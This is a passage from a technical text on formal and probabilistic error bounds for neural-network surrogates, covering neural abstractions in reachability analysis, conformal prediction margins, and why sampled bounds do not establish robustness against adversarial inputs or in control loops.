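Modeling the surrogate's error as a disturbance d in the equation can require a much smaller margin than enlarging the unsafe set once for the whole run. Suppose N(x) = −2x, so the system returns to zero. An error bound that uses only the size of the slope, and not its sign, grows to 9.5ε after 1.5 time units. The actual deviation never exceeds ε/2, because the system keeps correcting it. A reachability tool that includes d in the equation can account for this correction.

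The ReLUs divide the states into regions, called modes, and within each mode the equation is linear apart from the disturbance. Abate and colleagues analyzed this system with SpaceEx, a tool for such systems, and compared it with Flow*, which works on the nonlinear equations directly.

| System | Flow* (s) | Neural abstraction (s) | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 | 215 | 8 |
| Steam governor | 62 | 219 | 29 |
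| Exponential | error too large after 1,034 | 308 | 12 |
| Water tank | no result | 49 | 6 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | no result | 19 | 12 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | no result | 59 | 32 |

Flow* relies on derivatives, and the last two systems have places where the slope of f is infinite. On systems where Flow* works well, the abstraction is slower. Proving the error bound takes the most time, and a large number of modes overloads SpaceEx. The networks in these tests had at most 28 hidden neurons.

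### A bound that holds with a stated probability

When every proved bound is too large, sampling can give a smaller margin with a weaker guarantee. Replacing the activations in Kern and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 classifier with polynomials lowered its accuracy only from 77.28% to 75.13%, which suggests that the actual error on most images is far below the proved bound of 18.64.

Conformal prediction turns such observations into a bound. We draw n inputs independently from a fixed distribution, compute the largest output error at each, and sort the n values. If we draw one more input from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order. The new error is therefore at most the k-th smallest value with probability at least k/(n + 1). With 999 samples, the 990th smallest value bounds the new error with probability at least 99%. This method requires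 running both networks but not analyzing them.

In the running example with h = 1 and inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, a large sample gives a margin of about 0.156 for a probability of 90% and 0.163 for 99%. The proved bound is 0.192, so the gain is small. The gain is larger for deep networks, where the proved bound can be many times the typical error.

The stated probability also averages over the draw of the n samples, and an unlucky draw gives a bound that is too low. If we use the largest of 1,000 sampled errors, there is up to a 37% chance that more than one input in a thousand has a larger error. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes about 13,800 samples.

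With a conformal margin, a proof on g shows only that f gives the correct class, with the stated probability, at an input drawn from the distribution. This does not establish that f is robust, because an attacker can search for inputs where f fails instead of drawing them at random. For example, if the error is large only where 20 particular coordinates of the input are all in the top tenth of their range, a uniform sample lands in that region with probability 10⁻²⁰, but a search that follows the gradient may find it quickly.

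Kern and colleagues measured a similar failure for the ranges of hidden neurons. Designers of encrypted networks usually estimate these ranges from data, and the polynomials diverge outside them. For one CIFAR-10 network, no image in a second, similar dataset pushed a neuron outside its sampled range. After a search chose small rotations and noise to apply to the images, 46.70% of them did. A change of distribution alone can also cause failures. Ranges sampled from one set of handwritten digits failed on 5.18% of the unaltered images from another.

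In a control loop, the failure probabilities of the readings add up. If a bound can fail with probability 0.001 at each reading, it is only guaranteed to hold over 300 readings with probability 70%. The inputs also depend on earlier commands, so they do not follow the distribution of the samples. A better method is to simulate whole runs from random starting states and record the largest error in each. A bound on that error then has one failure probability for the whole run, provided that new runs start from the same distribution and the simulation uses the loop that will be deployed.
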